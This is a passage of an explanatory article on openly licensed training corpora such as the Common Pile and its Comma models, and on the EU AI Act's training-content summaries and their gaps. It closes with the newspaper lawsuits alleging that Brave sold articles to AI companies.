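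The team also avoided text written by AI models, since nobody has established who can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Some errors will remain, because owners can change their licences after the crawl, and a public-domain government report may quote a book that is still in copyright.

Before training on the corpus, the team deleted repetitive text, including licence statements. So even here, a model usually learns from text without its notice, and the licence has to be recorded separately. The news articles are an exception, because the team put the title and byline at the start of each one. Kandpal and colleagues point out that someone who redistributes the dataset can credit authors fairly easily. Tracing a model's answer back to the authors who influenced it is still a research problem.

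### Models trained on openly licensed text

Kandpal's team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of mostly unlicensed text. The 1-trillion-token model beat all its comparison models, including Meta's first Llama, on over half of the tests. It did especially well on programming and factual knowledge, but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations.

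This comparison accounts for computing budgets but does not isolate the effect of the licences. The rival models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers had learned a lot about filtering text by the time the Comma models were trained. In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect better, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The Common Pile beat three earlier collections of open text on every test, but FineWeb, a corpus of ordinary web text, did best on most of them. The Common Pile led only on the tests of academic and scientific knowledge.

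Restricting a corpus to open licences therefore weakens some results, at least for this mixture. The weak results on everyday common sense are not surprising, because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. The people who write such pages rarely think of open licensing, which is often a policy at government offices and scientific journals.

The supply of text is a more serious limit. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team repeated the same mixture about twice, so the model trained on some sources up to 16 times. The model was still competitive with Llama 2, but Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size that trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat it on most tests. Open text was enough to match the models of 2023, but nobody has shown that there is enough for a much longer training run.

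### The EU's public summaries of training content

The Common Pile's makers published their sources voluntarily. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format of the summary.

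A company that crawled websites itself, or had someone do it on its behalf, must give:

- the names and purposes of its crawlers, and how they treated robots.txt and paywalls;
- the months in which it collected the data, and the kinds of sites and content;
- the names of the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each.

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. All companies must also describe how they respected reservations of rights, including which opt-out signals they obeyed.

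The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, the office sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

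Few companies had published a summary in the first months. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found four summaries, all from smaller companies or open projects, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Microsoft had published a similar document for its Phi-4 model without calling it a summary. Microsoft answered the document's question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

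Blankvoort and colleagues scored the documents against 242 criteria. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with an A for transparency, and Phi-4 got a D. These grades measure how clearly and fully a company filled in the form, not whether its answers are true.

### What the summaries leave out

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries will help rightholders assess whether companies met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. They may help a large publisher whose domain is on the list, but a small publisher will often learn nothing from them.

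The list of domains covers only what the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape on its behalf. Public datasets, including Common Crawl's releases, belong in a different part of the form, where the developer has to name and link only the large ones. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would not have to list any domains. The editor of the *Skerry Post* would learn only that the developer had used Common Crawl. The form has no field for the extractor, and the developer has to describe only in general terms how it chose part of a dataset, so the editor couldn't tell whether the ferry article was in the training text.

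If the developer ran its own crawler, the *Skerry Post* would probably be too small to be in the top 10%. The European Commission recommends that companies tell rightholders on request whether they used a particular domain, but this is voluntary. Even a listed domain can be uninformative if it belongs to a storage company, as is the case for many images.

Companies filling in the form do not have to list individual works, authors or licences, or give the proportions in which they mixed their sources. For the total amount of text, a company ticks one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. For licensed material, it only answers yes or no and gives the type of content. The Commission defends these limits as a way to protect trade secrets, and the Act requires a summary that is comprehensive rather than technically detailed. A full list of works would also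 be enormous. These reasons don't justify leaving out the name of the extractor, which would take one line and reveal very little to a competitor.

Terms can also get lost when one company builds on another's model. A company that modifies someone else's model has to describe only the data it added, and should link to the original model's summary if there is one. One of the four summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues found was for Bielik, a Polish model based on one from Mistral. They found no summary from Mistral, so readers could not trace the original model's data through these summaries.

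California also has a disclosure law of this kind. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such laws will not make companies accountable as long as the practices and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. The choice of extractor is one such practice.

### News articles sold through a search index

A summary is weakest when the developer gets its data from an intermediary. On 2 November 2026, *The New York Times* sued Brave, which makes a web browser and runs a search engine. The companies behind the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Orlando Sentinel* and New York's *Daily News* filed their own suit the same day. They allege that Brave copied their articles and bypassed their paywalls (Katz, 2026, *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*).

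The newspapers also accuse Brave of selling the articles to AI companies. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *New York Times sues Brave over alleged content scraping*, the *Times* names Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as Brave's customers. None of them is a defendant. In their complaint, the other publishers call Brave "an AI 'fence' that sells stolen content to third parties", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026).

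Brave says it does what every search engine does, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). The company charges $5 for 1,000 searches of its index, which holds more than 30 billion pages. No court has ruled on the newspaper's allegations, and a sale to an AI company would not in itself prove that a model was trained on the articles, because the customer might use the search results only to answer its users' questions.

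Suppose a developer trained on news articles from a search index. A search result normally includes the page's address, so the developer could record where each article came from. But a newspaper's robots.txt file and subscription terms apply to visits to its own site. The developer never visited that site, so it could truthfully say that its own crawler had obeyed every robots.txt file.

The EU's form would reveal little about such a purchase. If the search company had crawled on the developer's behalf, the developer would have to list the main domains. If the search company had built its index for its own purposes and sold access, the articles would probably count as a private dataset from a third party. The developer would then have to name the dataset only if its use was already publicly known. Otherwise, it could describe the dataset in general terms, such as "news articles in English".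 If the developer used the articles only to answer questions, the form would not require it to mention them.
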